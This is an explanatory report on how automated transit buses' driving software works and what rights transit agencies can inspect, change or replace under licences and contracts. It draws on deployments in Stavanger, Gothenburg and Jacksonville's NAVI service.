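# Who controls the driving software of automated buses: proprietary and open systems, and what a transit agency can inspect, change or replace

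## What is the driving software of an automated bus, and what does it mean to own it?

An automated bus is a bus or smaller shuttle driven by a computer system, usually called an automated driving system (ADS). An ADS is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task within set operating conditions, which are the roads, speeds, weather and hours the developer designed it for. In *Transit Bus Automation Market Assessment*, a study for the US Federal Transit Administration, Cregger, Cooper and colleagues (2023) distinguish an ADS from driver assistance, such as automatic emergency braking, which only supports a human driver. The transit industry is mostly aiming for what the engineering body SAE International calls Level 4, at which no human driver needs to be present while the vehicle stays within its operating conditions.

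A public agency provides the bus service and answers for it to riders, whoever runs the vehicles, but it rarely writes the driving software. An ADS supplier usually writes it and keeps the source code, the human-readable form of the program, to itself. Such software is proprietary, which means the owner keeps the right to change it. Open-source software has a public licence that lets anyone read it, change it and pass it on. An agency's control over how its buses drive depends partly on which kind of software it gets, and also on what the word "software" covers, which is much more than one program.

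### One trip through the system

Engineers at the University of Waterloo in Canada built a campus shuttle, ran it every weekday for almost two years, and described how each part works in *WATonoBus* (Bhatt, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Commercial suppliers disclose much less. In *Autonomous Driving System*, the shuttle maker Navya describes its product only as a combination of sensors, controllers and "proprietary software". The Waterloo shuttle is therefore a good example to follow around its route.

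Six cameras, three lidars (laser scanners), two radars and a satellite receiver send measurements to the bus's onboard computer. Cameras capture colour and texture, lidar measures shape and distance, and radar measures speed and keeps working in snow and fog.

The software next calculates exactly where the bus is, a step called localisation. The shuttle combines corrected satellite signals with a high-definition map that divides the route into short, equal intervals and stores a record for each one. If the satellite signal drops out, the software matches lidar readings against light poles, building walls and kerbs on the map to track the shuttle's position long enough for it to stop safely. The map is part of the driving system, and someone has to update it when the street changes.

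Perception turns raw data into a list of objects. A neural network finds and labels objects in the camera images, while a separate routine removes the road surface from the lidar data and groups the remaining points into clusters. The lidar routine picks up things the camera network may not recognise, such as geese. The program then merges the results. If lidar and radar both register an object and the camera network has no label for it, the object stays on the list as "unknown".

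The software also has to estimate where those objects are going. *One Stack to Rule them All* (Ochs, Doll and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works in the driving software that a group at the FZI research centre in Karlsruhe, Germany, wrote for its own test vehicles. The program assigns each road user to a lane and weighs the possible routes. It assumes that cars keep near the middle of the lane and bicycles near the edge, and it projects pedestrians forward at constant speed or acceleration. The group also has a neural network for the same job, which produces several scored forecasts for each road user.

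The system uses that forecast to plan the vehicle's movements. The Waterloo shuttle is always in one of a few defined states: normal driving, handling an intersection, pulling over, boarding passengers, merging back into traffic, or an emergency. Near a bus stop, the software switches to pulling over, scans up to 20 metres of road for a free spot and plots a smooth curve into it. After passengers board, the shuttle merges only if no vehicle is approaching from behind.

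Control converts the plan into speed and steering. The shuttle's target speed is 20 km/h. If there is an obstacle on the path, the controller computes the acceleration it needs as

a = −v² / (2(d − d_min)),

where v is the current speed, d the distance to the obstacle and d_min the smallest gap the bus must keep. Suppose d_min is 5 metres. At 20 km/h, an obstacle 15 metres ahead calls for braking of about 1.5 m/s², which passengers would hardly notice. At 8 metres the figure is about 5 m/s², and a standing passenger may fall. The minimum gap is one number that somebody chose, and changing it alters the ride without anyone rewriting the program.

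At this point, the Karlsruhe software runs programs called guards, which compare the planned path with the latest data and substitute a braking profile whenever the path violates a constraint. The guards start in the braking state and release the vehicle only when they detect no violation.

Finally, the commands have to reach the wheels. *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (2026) explains that drive-by-wire replaces the mechanical link between a driver's commands and the machinery with electronic controllers. In the research car described in *A Vehicle System for Navigating Among Vulnerable Road Users Including Remote Operation* (2025), a small program translates each driving command into messages for the car's own control unit and reads back the gear and steering angle. Whoever writes such a program needs to know the message format and the limits of the actuators, information the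 vehicle maker normally has. Cregger and colleagues found a lack of commercially available drive-by-wire components for buses, and reported that the difficulty of moving an automated driving system from one vehicle model to another had slowed its introduction to transit.

### What lies outside the vehicle

A dispatch system tells the bus where to go. In Karlsruhe, a module called mission control takes trip requests from a booking system and rejects those the vehicle cannot carry out.

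People also supervise automated buses remotely. In Stavanger, Norway, where an automated bus has carried passengers since 2022, control-centre staff follow it through cameras over a 5G network. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Norge får første selvkjørende buss i Europa* (2026), the bus needs their permission to change lanes or overtake. Such a bus waits behind a stopped van until someone in the control centre responds, so the supervision software is in practice part of the driving, even though it runs in another building. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) divides local planning into choosing a behaviour, a path and the speed along that path, to show where a remote operator's input enters.

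The supplier usually runs an update server that sends new software versions to the vehicles over the mobile network. Developers use other tools, away from the road, to store recordings of past trips, train neural networks on labelled examples, and try out new versions in simulation. The Karlsruhe group builds digital copies of its test areas and scripts the behaviour of other road users to test a version before taking it to the site.

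### The software as a set of assets

An agency that asks for "the software" could mean any of the following:

- the source code of the vehicle programs, and of the dispatch and supervision systems
- the weights, which are the learned numbers in the neural networks
- training data and recordings from the road
- maps of the route
- route settings, such as stops, speeds, minimum gaps and permitted manoeuvres
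- build tools, which turn source code into the program that runs on the bus
- simulation models and test scenarios
- the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

The parts of a driving system can have different owners, and a customer may control one part while having no access to another. The vendor AutonomouStuff advertises a system that lets users teach the vehicle a route, adjust its speed and choose a more aggressive or more passive driving style through a web page, without needing the source code. Apollo, one of the two most prominent open-source driving systems (the other is Autoware), has public source code, but Ochs and colleagues note that some of its functions are available only through closed cloud services. Jung, Paek and Kong (2025), in *Open-Source Autonomous Driving Software Platforms*, also class maps, sensors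 and simulators as infrastructure, separate from the core driving modules. An agency with a complete copy of those modules would still need a map.

The safety case is the least portable asset on the list. Urban Transport Magazine's *Stavanger as a European real-world testbed* reports that, for Norwegian deployments, the roads authority requires safety cases and risk assessments for the specific route and vehicle configuration. A safety case accepted for one route therefore does not cover another route, or the same route with a differently configured bus.

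### Why source code no longer describes the whole system

In conventional software the rules are in the code. An engineer who reads the Waterloo braking formula knows what the bus will do at any given distance. A neural network is different. Its basic unit multiplies each input by a number, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b).

The source code contains the formula. The values of w and b, called the weights, come from training, in which a computer adjusts them over many examples until the outputs are mostly right. Two buses can run identical code with different weights, and one may detect a pedestrian in snow that the other misses. An engineer could not tell which bus is which by reading the weights, but might be able to by testing both on the same images.

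Bhatt and colleagues used a published network design, YOLOv4, for their cameras and retrained it with data from their campus. Retraining changes what the shuttle detects but not the formulas. It also requires data, which an organization using somebody else's network may not have. Apollo comes with more than 25 trained networks but not necessarily their training data, and Ochs and colleagues write that this makes the networks hard to reuse on other vehicle setups. An agency with the code and weights but no training data could run the system it had, but would find it much harder to adapt it to new cameras or find out which kinds of street were missing from the training.

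The share of learned parts varies between designs. The Waterloo group built its decision module from explicit states and rules, partly because people can interpret it. The Karlsruhe group keeps a rule-based planner downstream of its neural networks so that the system outputs only drivable paths. At the other extreme, "end-to-end" designs use one network for most of the processing between sensor data and driving commands, so their source code reveals the least about how they drive.

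### Who is involved

The Stavanger service involves six organisations. Kolumbus is the agency, and Vy Buss is the contractor that runs the service. Karsan, a Turkish manufacturer, makes the vehicle, and ADASTEC supplies the ADS. Applied Autonomy supplies the control system (Awan, 2026). The Norwegian Public Roads Administration is the regulator that issues the permit. Vy Buss bought the bus, according to Busworld Europe. Any software rights that came with the purchase would presumably belong to Vy Buss, and Kolumbus would get them only if its contract with Vy Buss passed them on.

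An incident in Gothenburg, Sweden, illustrates how knowledge is divided in such an arrangement. Vy also runs a bus with ADASTEC software there, for the agency Västtrafik. In October 2025 something went wrong on a test drive with about six Vy employees, a safety driver and an ADASTEC technician on board. The Machine Record's *An incident with Vy's autonomous bus on Underåsgatan in Gothenburg* draws on Vy's report to the Swedish transport regulator. Vy asked ADASTEC how it could be sure that the fault lay in obstacle avoidance alone, and whether it would be safe to continue after replacing a lidar mount. The column for the answers is empty in the released copy, though ADASTEC may well have answered elsewhere. Still, Vy could not settle either question by itself, and Västtrafik was one step further removed from ADASTEC.

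A transit agency still has legal duties when its supplier holds the knowledge of how the driving software works. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration administers the federal vehicle safety standards, and the manufacturer certifies that its vehicle meets them. An agency that spends federal transit money must check that the certification label is on the bus. The Federal Transit Administration's *Official Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) add that when a public body hires a private company to run an automated service, the same disability-access requirements apply as if the public body ran it.

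### Owning a bus and holding a licence

Buying a bus transfers a physical object: the body, the battery, the sensors, the computer. The program on the computer follows other rules.

Copyright in a program initially belongs to whoever wrote it, or to that person's employer. It covers both the source code and the machine-readable version, and gives the holder control over copying and adaptation. It does not protect the underlying ideas, so a competitor may write its own program that drives a bus equally well. Trade secret law protects valuable information for as long as the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. This gives suppliers a reason to be wary of sharing code with a public body, which may have to release documents on request. It is less clear whether copyright covers weights, because copyright law generally requires a human author and weights are produced by a training process.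 If copyright does not apply, suppliers can still rely on secrecy and contracts.

A licence is permission to do what the rights holder could otherwise forbid. It may limit use to certain vehicles, a certain route or a set number of years. It may also forbid trying to reconstruct the source code or transferring the licence to a new operating contractor. An agency can therefore own a bus but lose the right to run its driving software when the licence ends. Many agencies do not own the vehicle either. Grants tend to fund short pilots with rented or leased vehicles, according to *Automated Mobility* (2026), a position paper by the International Association of Public Transport (UITP).

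A supplier could instead sell the copyright itself, but a company that hopes to offer the same system to fifty cities has little reason to do so. The agency needs permission and materials for particular tasks, and has little need for the right to exclude everyone else. Contracts can provide the permission and materials in many combinations, including through escrow, in which the supplier deposits code with a third party for release in agreed circumstances.

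### Four powers

Asking what an agency can do with the software is more useful than asking whether the agency owns it. Four powers matter, and each requires different assets: inspecting the system, deciding on its settings and updates, modifying it, and replacing it with another supplier's.

| Power | What the agency can do | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Find out how the system works and why it acted as it did | Recorded data, version history and safety case; for a deeper examination, source code, weights and test tools |
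| Decide on settings and updates | Set routes, speeds and limits; accept, delay or refuse a new version | Access to route settings, a description of each update, test scenarios, a say over the update server |
| Modify | Change the program or retrain its networks, directly or through a hired firm | Source code, weights, training data, build tools, simulation, a licence that allows changes, a revised safety case |
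| Replace | Put another supplier's system into service | Drive-by-wire specifications, reusable maps and recordings, links to dispatch and supervision, a new safety case |

A crash in Gothenburg on 25 May 2026 illustrates the differences. About an hour after its first trip with passengers, Västtrafik's bus met an oncoming tour bus that passed close to the centre line. The ADS braked hard, stopping the bus from 27 km/h in 2.84 seconds. A tram about 12 metres behind could not stop in time and hit it. The Machine Record's *A tram ran into the back of Vy's autonomous bus in Gothenburg* reports Vy's conclusion that the tram had probably followed too closely, but that the hard braking may have disrupted traffic. Recordings would help an agency establish whether the perception software misplaced the tour bus or the planner overreacted to a correct position. If the cause was a safety margin that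 the supplier lets the customer adjust, changing the setting might be enough. A fault in a neural network would require retraining, which needs everything in the third row of the table. An agency that had lost confidence in the ADS would want to know whether the bus could run with a different one.

That last option does not depend on seeing the old supplier's code. The Karlsruhe group uses shuttles made by the French company EasyMile, and *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction* (2026) describes one of them as having the researchers' own sensors and driving software. For this, the researchers needed a vehicle that would accept their commands. An agency that had all the source code could read a great deal of it, but could change very little without build tools or training data.

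### How far automated transit has come

By late 2026 a few public services had permission to run without a safety driver. Norway granted it for the Stavanger bus in the spring. In July, Teknisk Ukeblad reported that the bus was due to start running driverless later that month, with an attendant on board to help passengers, and called this a European first. But Kaleva's *Robottibussit huristelevat nyt Tampereella ilman turvakuljettajia* (2026) had reported in June that robot buses in Tampere, Finland, were already running without safety drivers. *Autonomes Fahren im ÖPNV* (Kugoth, 2026) reports that cars in Tallinn also drive without safety drivers, using a roof-mounted kit of sensors and computers fitted by a Berlin start-up, and that on-demand bus pilots are planned in two German states.

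Elsewhere progress is slower. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Göteborg gir opp selvkjørende buss*, Västtrafik abandoned its central Gothenburg pilot after the crash, and its project leader told a newspaper that the city-centre traffic was too complex for today's technology. Japan plans to test driverless public buses from fiscal year 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Japan to test driverless buses for public transit from fiscal year 2027* (2026). In the United States, Jacksonville, Florida, opened a public service with automated vans in 2025, but FTA's 2026 guidance describes fully automated buses without attendants as "not yet publicly available".

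Robotaxis in China and the United States are much further along than automated buses, but little of their technology is available for transit. UITP finds that few suppliers deliver robust self-driving systems, and that agencies and operators who are ready to start often struggle to get one. It estimates that manufacturers need demand for several tens of thousands of vehicles to have a viable business case. An agency that wants a handful of shuttles is therefore badly placed to insist on source code, or on a vehicle that will accept a competitor's software.

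## What does a transit agency receive today when it buys or hires automated vehicles?

Transit agencies generally sign a contract for a vehicle, a service or a number of rides, and get whatever control over the driving software comes with it. Depending on the contract, an agency may still have buses that a driver can operate when it ends, or it may have no vehicles it can run.

### Buying rides

In the simplest deal, an agency pays a company for trips in vehicles that the company owns and runs with its own software. Valley Metro, the transit agency for the Phoenix area in Arizona, did this with Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. According to FTA, which put $250,000 into the project, the aim was to carry users of the agency's RideChoice programme in Waymo vehicles. Valley Metro employees took the first rides, and on-road testing ended in summer 2020.

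Arlington, Texas, has run a similar arrangement for longer. In March 2021 it added automated vehicles from the ADS supplier May Mobility to an on-demand service it already offered with the ride-sharing company Via. The fleet consisted of four Lexus SUVs and a small Polaris shuttle for wheelchair users. A federal grant of $1.7 million paid for the first year, and further public funding extended the service through at least 2024. May Mobility later replaced the fleet with Toyota Sienna vans, one of them wheelchair-accessible.

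A city might like this model because it can get newer vehicles without owning the old ones or having to find a use for them, as Arlington did. The company also carries the risk that its sensors and computers will be out of date in three years.

The drawback is that when the contract ends, May Mobility can take away the vans and the software, along with any maps and recordings that the contract does not assign to the city. Arlington would still have its on-demand service and could hire another company to supply vehicles for it, but it could not keep the same automated vans running without May Mobility's agreement. A city that buys rides has a form of the last of the four powers over software, replacement, because it can change supplier without removing anything from a vehicle. It can inspect the system or influence updates only as far as its contract allows.

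### Buying a bus with a driving system fitted

Connecticut's transport department chose full-size buses for its project on CTfastrak, a bus rapid transit corridor that links New Britain and Hartford. New Flyer, a large North American bus manufacturer, makes the 40-foot electric buses, and Forterra, an automated vehicle specialist formerly called Robotic Research, supplies the ADS. The two main applications are platooning, in which buses follow each other closely as a group, and precision docking, in which the bus stops at a small and consistent distance from the platform. A federal grant contributes $2 million. FTA lists the project as "In Planning", but it may be further along, because FTA gives the same status to the Jacksonville service, which opened in 2025.

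When a project like this ends, the agency still has a bus that a driver should be able to operate with the automation switched off. New Flyer sells the same model for ordinary service. Having a usable bus seems valuable if the project falls short. Pierce Transit, in Washington State, did not get the automated emergency braking it had planned to test, but it still had 30 working buses. It had narrowed the project to driver assistance and never activated the automation while the buses were carrying paying passengers.

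Owning the bus does not give the agency the knowledge needed to change how it drives. In Connecticut, that knowledge is split between New Flyer, which knows how the brakes and steering respond, and Forterra, which knows what its software commands. If a bus repeatedly stopped 10 centimetres too far from the platform, the cause might be an error in the position estimate, a badly chosen setting, or a steering actuator that reacts late. The department would probably need both companies to find out which.

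Other American projects also get the bus and the ADS from different suppliers. In Houston, Phoenix Motorcars is to provide the bus and Perrone Robotics the ADS. A University of Iowa project put an ADS on a small bus with a Ford chassis and tested it on a 47-mile loop through rural areas and small towns until May 2023. Lane Transit District in Oregon used much less automation. Its 60-foot New Flyer bus kept itself in lane and docked at platforms on a 1.5-mile section of a rapid transit route. An agency that needs only automated docking can leave most of the driving to a person, and it loses less if the supplier withdraws.

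### Hiring a complete service: Jacksonville's NAVI

The Jacksonville Transportation Authority (JTA) in Florida wanted a new automated transit line, including the street equipment, the vehicles and the people to run them. It opened the line, called the Neighborhood Autonomous Vehicle Innovation service (NAVI), on 30 June 2025. NAVI runs on a 3.5-mile loop, mostly along Bay Street in the city centre. It was the first phase of a larger plan, the Ultimate Urban Circulator, in which automated vehicles would also replace the city's Skyway monorail on its elevated track and continue into nearby neighbourhoods.

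The fleet consists of 14 electric Ford E-Transit vans with up to nine passenger seats each. JTA's *U2C NAVI Case Study* lists ten cameras, seven radars and four lidars per van, and an ADS from the software company Oxa. Beep, a company that runs automated shuttles for public and private customers, operates the service under a contract that JTA puts at $36 million. Beep (2025) says the contract covers five years of operation and maintenance. Balfour Beatty, a construction company, was the main contractor above Beep and Oxa.

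JTA had considerable influence over the vans before they entered service. Beep built them to more than 200 requirements that JTA treated as non-negotiable, and JTA put them through 81 tests and 35 scenarios before approving them for Bay Street. JTA's own engineers mapped the route in detail. Its staff monitor the vans from a control centre and can intervene remotely. An attendant who could take over sat behind the wheel on every NAVI trip (Wilson, 2026, *Is America's 'First Autonomous Transit System' Really Dead?*).

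*Duval DOGE questions autonomous vehicle program* (Jacksonville Today, 2025) reports that the first phase cost $65 million, of which JTA paid $40 million and the federal and state governments paid $12.5 million each. Much of the work went into fibre cables, passenger shelters, roadside communication units, and sensors that detect pedestrians and floodwater, none of which has an Oxa software licence that could expire.

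It is harder to establish what JTA acquired in the driving system itself. A brief search for the contracts and JTA board papers found no terms on intellectual property, recorded data or the end of the contract, though JTA may well have such terms in its files. Without seeing those terms, outsiders cannot tell whether JTA may keep the recordings from Bay Street, or whether its map is in a form that another supplier's ADS could use.

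#### A question travels down the chain

In November 2025, JTA disclosed that Oxa was leaving passenger transport and would end its support for the vans. JTA heard this from Balfour Beatty, according to Jacksonville Daily Record's *Autonomous NAVI transportation system could face dead end* (2025), and wrote to Balfour Beatty for a remedy. JTA's chief executive, Nat Ford, told a city council committee that Balfour Beatty had to provide the service for five years and that JTA would not pay for the software problem.

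Balfour Beatty told Action News Jax, in *Software issue could put the brakes on self-driving function of NAVI shuttles*, that it had delivered the project and met all its contractual obligations. It said that software maintenance was the responsibility of the vehicle operator, Beep, and that it understood from Beep that JTA had a solution in place.

JTA expected its main contractor, Balfour Beatty, to solve the problem, and Balfour Beatty was relying on Beep for news of what JTA had arranged. Both could have been describing their contracts accurately. Balfour Beatty may have promised five years of service and passed that duty on to Beep, or its obligation may have ended when it handed over the corridor. JTA's reference to a $36 million contract "with Beep" fits the second explanation slightly better but does not prove it.

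A technical question would have had to take a similar route. If a van braked sharply for no obvious reason, JTA could check its control centre's records and ask Beep, which would have to ask Oxa about anything that depended on the program's internals. Each company has its own view of what it may disclose and who should pay for the work. In Gothenburg, the Norwegian operator Vy was one step closer to its ADS supplier than JTA was, but still could not confirm the cause of a fault by itself.

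#### Riders and costs

JTA (2026) reports that NAVI carried more than 15,200 passengers and covered more than 61,000 miles in autonomous mode in its first year, without a safety incident caused by the driving system. That mileage equals roughly 17,400 trips around a 3.5-mile loop, so the vans picked up fewer than one passenger per loop on average. With so few riders, JTA had little fare revenue to offset the cost and few political allies to defend it, though low ridership is weak evidence of the quality of Oxa's software.

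Ridership also fell by about 15 percent from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, according to Action News Jax's *‘Ready to pull the plug’* (2026). The service had been free until October 2025, when JTA introduced a $1.75 fare. By the end of that month the vans had averaged 76 passengers a day, compared with JTA's projection of 280 by 2035. Ford argued that riders would come once hotels, a museum and a university campus opened along the route.

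Some of the early passengers were JTA staff on paid time. Jacksonville Daily Record's *Duval DOGE probes ‘disappointing’ ridership numbers for autonomous shuttle system* (2025) reports that more than 50 employees, consultants and interns signed up for shifts on the vans after an internal email said JTA was "in dire need of riders". Ford called the shifts an ambassador programme to help the public get used to the service. The passenger total probably overstates public demand somewhat, but nobody has published a corrected figure.

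An analysis by The Florida Times-Union, which the Jacksonville Daily Record cites, put JTA's cost at $370 per passenger. If JTA paid the $36 million in equal yearly installments, the first year's $7.2 million would come to about $470 for each of the 15,200 passengers, a cruder estimate but of the same order. A hired service costs more per passenger when few people ride, because most of the bill stays the same whether a van carries nine passengers or none.

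News4JAX's *JTA fare cuts came amid budget shortfall, lower NAVI ridership* (2026) reports that by January 2026 JTA was about $19 million over budget for the year, and that the city council's auditor attributed $7 million of the overrun to the operating costs of the NAVI van service. JTA expected to save $1.72 million by running the vans every 12 minutes instead of every seven, according to Jacksonville Daily Record's *JTA cutting services, increasing fares to make up for projected budget deficit*.

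#### The suspension

In September 2026 JTA announced that it would suspend NAVI, reportedly for lack of money. Wilson describes a $39 million budget shortfall that also temporarily closed the Skyway and led to nearly 200 job losses.

But the private provider's software was also about to expire. Cleveland Ferguson, JTA's interim chief executive, gave this as the reason the vans would revert to manual operation, according to a News4JAX report of 17 September, which a member quoted in thelakelander's forum thread *Let's Get Back to the Basics at JTA* (2026). The quoted passage gives 1 January 2027 as the date of the pause and about $487,000 a month as the expected saving, but it does not make clear whether any of the vans would still carry passengers.

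The forum member wondered whether the software alone cost that much, which seems unlikely. Beep's contract averages $600,000 a month over five years, so the saving probably includes attendants, maintenance and other running costs.

The budget shortfall explains the suspension better than the software does. In the same round of cuts, JTA closed the Skyway monorail, which does not use Oxa's system. JTA had also been looking for savings on NAVI before then. The end of Oxa's support does seem to have affected the timing, since the pause begins just after the end of 2026, when the Jacksonville Daily Record had reported that the support would stop. Even with a healthy budget, JTA would have needed another ADS or human drivers in January 2027.

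#### What JTA has left

JTA keeps the control centre, the roadside equipment, the shelters, its route map and presumably the vans. The vans are ordinary Fords with a steering wheel and pedals, so a person can still drive them without an ADS.

JTA also keeps obligations to the governments that helped to pay. In November 2025 Ford warned that even pausing the service would put $25.5 million of federal and state funding at risk. A year later, according to a Jacksonville Business Journal article quoted in thelakelander's thread, the board adopted a financial recovery plan that put long-term capital projects on hold and left the future of NAVI and the Skyway unresolved. Under the plan, JTA is to seek relief from its federal and state partners without triggering repayment of grants. Hiring a service therefore did not free JTA from the long-term commitments that come with owning infrastructure.

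JTA meant its next vehicles to come from HOLON, a German manufacturer of purpose-built automated shuttles that planned a factory in Jacksonville. In April 2025 JTA's board authorised 14 HOLON vehicles for the first phase, at $409,000 each, and 86 for later phases. Reports disagree about how firm the commitment is. Jacksonville Today describes 14 reserved vehicles and an option on 86 more, whereas Action News Jax wrote in July 2026 that the city had "pre-purchased" 100 for $40 million. One hundred vehicles at $409,000 would cost $40.9 million, so the $40 million is probably the price of the whole order and not a sum already paid. By July 2026 the factory had missed its planned start of construction, and HOLON gave no new date.

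If JTA had replaced the vans with HOLON shuttles, it would have owned more modern vehicles but depended more heavily on its ADS supplier. HOLON designed its shuttle without a steering wheel or pedals, so if the software licence expired, nobody could drive it along Bay Street manually, as they could with a converted van.

Council member Rory Diamond drew a different lesson from NAVI. He proposed paying companies such as Uber and Waymo for rides without building any infrastructure. "(We) can scale it up, scale it down," he told the Jacksonville Daily Record. He has a point about financial risk, because a city that buys rides can stop buying them. But the city would have even less say over the software than JTA had, and it would depend on companies whose main customers are elsewhere.

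### The three arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who owns the vehicles | What the agency can still use afterwards | What it loses without a further agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides from a fleet company (Phoenix, Arlington) | The fleet company | Its existing booking service, and any trip data the contract secured | Vehicles, driving software, remote supervision |
| Bus with a specialist's ADS (Connecticut) | The agency | A bus that a driver can operate | ADS updates and support, and possibly the right to run the ADS |
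| Complete service (Jacksonville) | Presumably the agency | Control centre, roadside equipment, vans that a person can drive | A supported ADS and the staff who ran the service |

FTA's descriptions of these projects do not mention any transfer of source code or model weights to the agency. The agency has the most leverage at the start, when it chooses the supplier and decides which tests the vehicles must pass. After that, its leverage comes mostly from being able to withhold payment or switch to another supplier, of which there are few.

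### Why agencies take what is available

The same few companies appear in many American projects. Beep ran the shuttles at a veterans' hospital in Palo Alto, California, and was to run another service, with Oxa's software, for older residents of Walnut Creek. The Palo Alto project began with a shuttle from Local Motors. After that company closed in 2022, the local agency eventually used one from Navya's successor. ADASTEC, Beep and May Mobility are the three suppliers on Florida's statewide purchasing contract for automated vehicles.

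Agencies have even fewer choices of software than that short list suggests. In Jacksonville, the operator Beep used Oxa's ADS, so it too needed a new source when Oxa left. Ford named two other providers to council members, Mobileye and a company that local reports spelled "ADUS Tech", presumably ADASTEC. JTA had by then spent about a decade studying and testing automated vehicles, so a smaller agency without that experience would struggle to name more.

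#### Federal rules on the vehicle

The Buy America rules further limit an agency's choice of vehicles. Federal transit money can generally pay for a bus only if final assembly takes place in the United States and more than 70 percent of its components, by cost, are domestic. JTA found that no American factory was making a purpose-built automated shuttle and expected none until 2027, so it had an American-made van converted.

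Safety rules had the same effect. Existing federal standards are written for vehicles with controls such as a steering wheel, so a vehicle without one needs an exemption. As JTA described the process, only the manufacturer can apply, approval takes about a year, and each exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. JTA also expected the federal durability test for new bus models, in Altoona, Pennsylvania, to take about nine months. It complained that the test requires a vehicle to drive through potholes that an automated one would steer around.

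These requirements all concern the vehicle. JTA noted that no federal standard or approval process existed for the driving software, which left agencies with differing state and local rules. A bus may wait months for proof that its frame can withstand potholes, but the agency has to work out for itself how to test the driving software. JTA asked the federal government to develop common tests for it.

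As a side effect, the rules help agencies worried about control, because they favour ordinary vehicles with an ADS added, which people can still drive if the software is withdrawn. JTA suggested leasing vehicles, or using federal money only for American-made components, as temporary ways to satisfy the domestic-content requirement. Leasing a foreign shuttle is the easiest way around the rules and gets an agency a better product sooner, but it could reduce the agency's control because it has no vehicle when the lease ends.

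#### One tender or several

Public buyers in Europe face a related dilemma over whether to tender for a complete system, in which one bidder provides the vehicles, the ADS and the supervision software, or to buy the parts separately.

An agency that buys a complete system has one company to hold responsible. This suits an agency without software engineers, because the supplier has to make the parts work together. But few companies can offer everything, and the chosen supplier has no reason to make its parts work with a competitor's. If the agency later wants a different automated driving system, it may have to replace the vehicles and the control centre as well.

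If an agency contracts separately for the bus and the ADS, more companies can bid, and the agency can in principle keep the bus and change the ADS. But the agency must then make them work together, including specifying how the ADS sends commands to the bus and how both report to the control centre. When something goes wrong, each supplier can blame another's part. Replacing one part also means revising the safety case. For an agency with two or three shuttles, this work could easily cost more than the competition saves.

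Stavanger is somewhere between the two, since the bus came with ADASTEC's driving system but the control system is another company's. The bus arrived with the software already connected to the brakes and steering, which is the most difficult connection to make. The connection to the control centre is easier to define, so an agency can more realistically insist on a choice of supplier there.

Jacksonville's experience suggests that a single contract may give an agency little control over the software supplier. JTA hired Balfour Beatty as its main contractor, but the service still combined a Ford van, Oxa's software and Beep's operation. Those companies remained separate, under agreements to which JTA may not have been a party. JTA could threaten to hold Balfour Beatty to its promise of five years' service, but that gave it no evident way to require Oxa to keep the software running or hand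 it over.

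## Which rights to the software can a contract give the agency?

A contract can give an agency almost any right to the driving software that the supplier is willing to sell. But the law provides few of these rights by default, so the agency has to ask for each one, preferably while suppliers are still competing for its business.

Many agencies have little practice in contracting for software rights. The National Academies' *Technology Contracting for Transit Projects* (2017), a legal study for American transit lawyers, includes a survey of 52 agencies, 43 of which had recently had a significant technology project. Only ten had written guidance or best practices for technology contracts, and 29 had none. The survey covers purchases such as fare, dispatch and phone systems. It predates most automated bus projects, and some agencies have probably improved since. The National Academies point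 out that agencies can also acquire technology through construction or vehicle contracts. Such a contract may describe the brakes in detail without specifying who may update the software that operates them.

### The scope of the licence

The limits in a licence affect how an agency can run its buses. If the licence names a route, the agency needs permission for a diversion that lasts all summer. If it names six vehicles, the agency may have no right to run the software on a seventh bought to replace a damaged one.

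The length of the licence matters most when the agency owns the bus. For federally funded vehicles, the Federal Transit Administration generally sets a minimum useful life of 12 years or 500,000 miles for a large, heavy-duty bus and four years or 100,000 miles for a light-duty vehicle. It waives this requirement for pilot projects under its innovation programme. An agency with a five-year software licence on a 12-year bus would have to renew at whatever price the supplier asked or use human drivers for the remaining seven years.

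A perpetual licence to run the last delivered version lets the agency put off that choice for a while. It costs the supplier little, so even a small agency may be able to get it. The licence becomes less useful as the street layout changes and security faults are found, because a right to run software does not include repairs. It is even less useful if the bus cannot start a trip without contacting the supplier's servers.

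Some suppliers license proprietary source code to customers who need to change it. According to the National Academies, the customer must usually keep the source code secret and pass on only the machine-readable program. Such a licence would let an agency, or a firm it hired, inspect and modify an automated driving system without the supplier making it open-source. A supplier might agree to this for a customer with 500 buses, but an agency with two shuttles would bring in too little revenue to justify the risk of a leak.

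### Ownership of work made for the agency

Copyright in a program initially belongs to whoever writes it, so an American agency that pays a contractor for software generally does not own it unless the contract says so. The National Academies therefore advise agencies to include a "work product" clause, which gives the agency the copyright in work made for it. They also cite an audit of California state agencies, more than half of which owned some intellectual property but did not know how much. Some of those agencies had given contractors a free licence to use or sell products they had paid to develop.

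Lawyers divide software into background intellectual property, which existed before the contract, and foreground intellectual property, which the parties develop under it. Suppose an agency pays its ADS supplier to write a docking manoeuvre for its platforms. A work product clause could give the agency the docking code. But that code relies on the supplier's existing software to find the platform and steer the bus, so the agency also needs a licence to the background software, at least for as long as it wants to run the docking function.

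Neural networks make the division harder. If the supplier retrains its pedestrian detector with recordings from the agency's streets, the new weights reflect both the agency's data and years of earlier training. The supplier will probably regard them as an improved version of its own product. The contract can prevent a later dispute by listing retrained weights under one heading or the other.

Ownership is most useful to an agency for things that another supplier could use: the route map, recordings, test scenarios, and specifications of the links to dispatch and the control centre. An agency that owns program code also has to find someone to maintain it. In a New York court case that the National Academies cite, a witness testified that the city's Metropolitan Transportation Authority generally avoided customised applications because supporting and maintaining them always became a problem.

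### What federal research money buys

When the Federal Transit Administration (FTA) pays for experimental, developmental or research work, the US government keeps a free, irrevocable licence to the resulting data and copyrights. An agency could easily read this as giving it a right to any automated driving system (ADS) in a federally funded project.

*Federal Transit Administration Clauses*, which the City of Everett, Washington, attaches to its contracts, is much narrower. The licence covers "subject data", defined as recorded information that the contract requires the contractor to deliver. This can include software, specifications, drawings and manuals. The government may use the subject data that the contractor develops under the contract and any copyright the contractor buys with federal assistance.

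Suppose a supplier finished its ADS three years ago and now receives federal money, through a city, to adapt it to a rapid transit line. Test reports and new docking code may fall under the licence if the contract requires the supplier to deliver them. The existing ADS does not, even when installed on a federally funded bus, because the supplier developed it earlier with other money.

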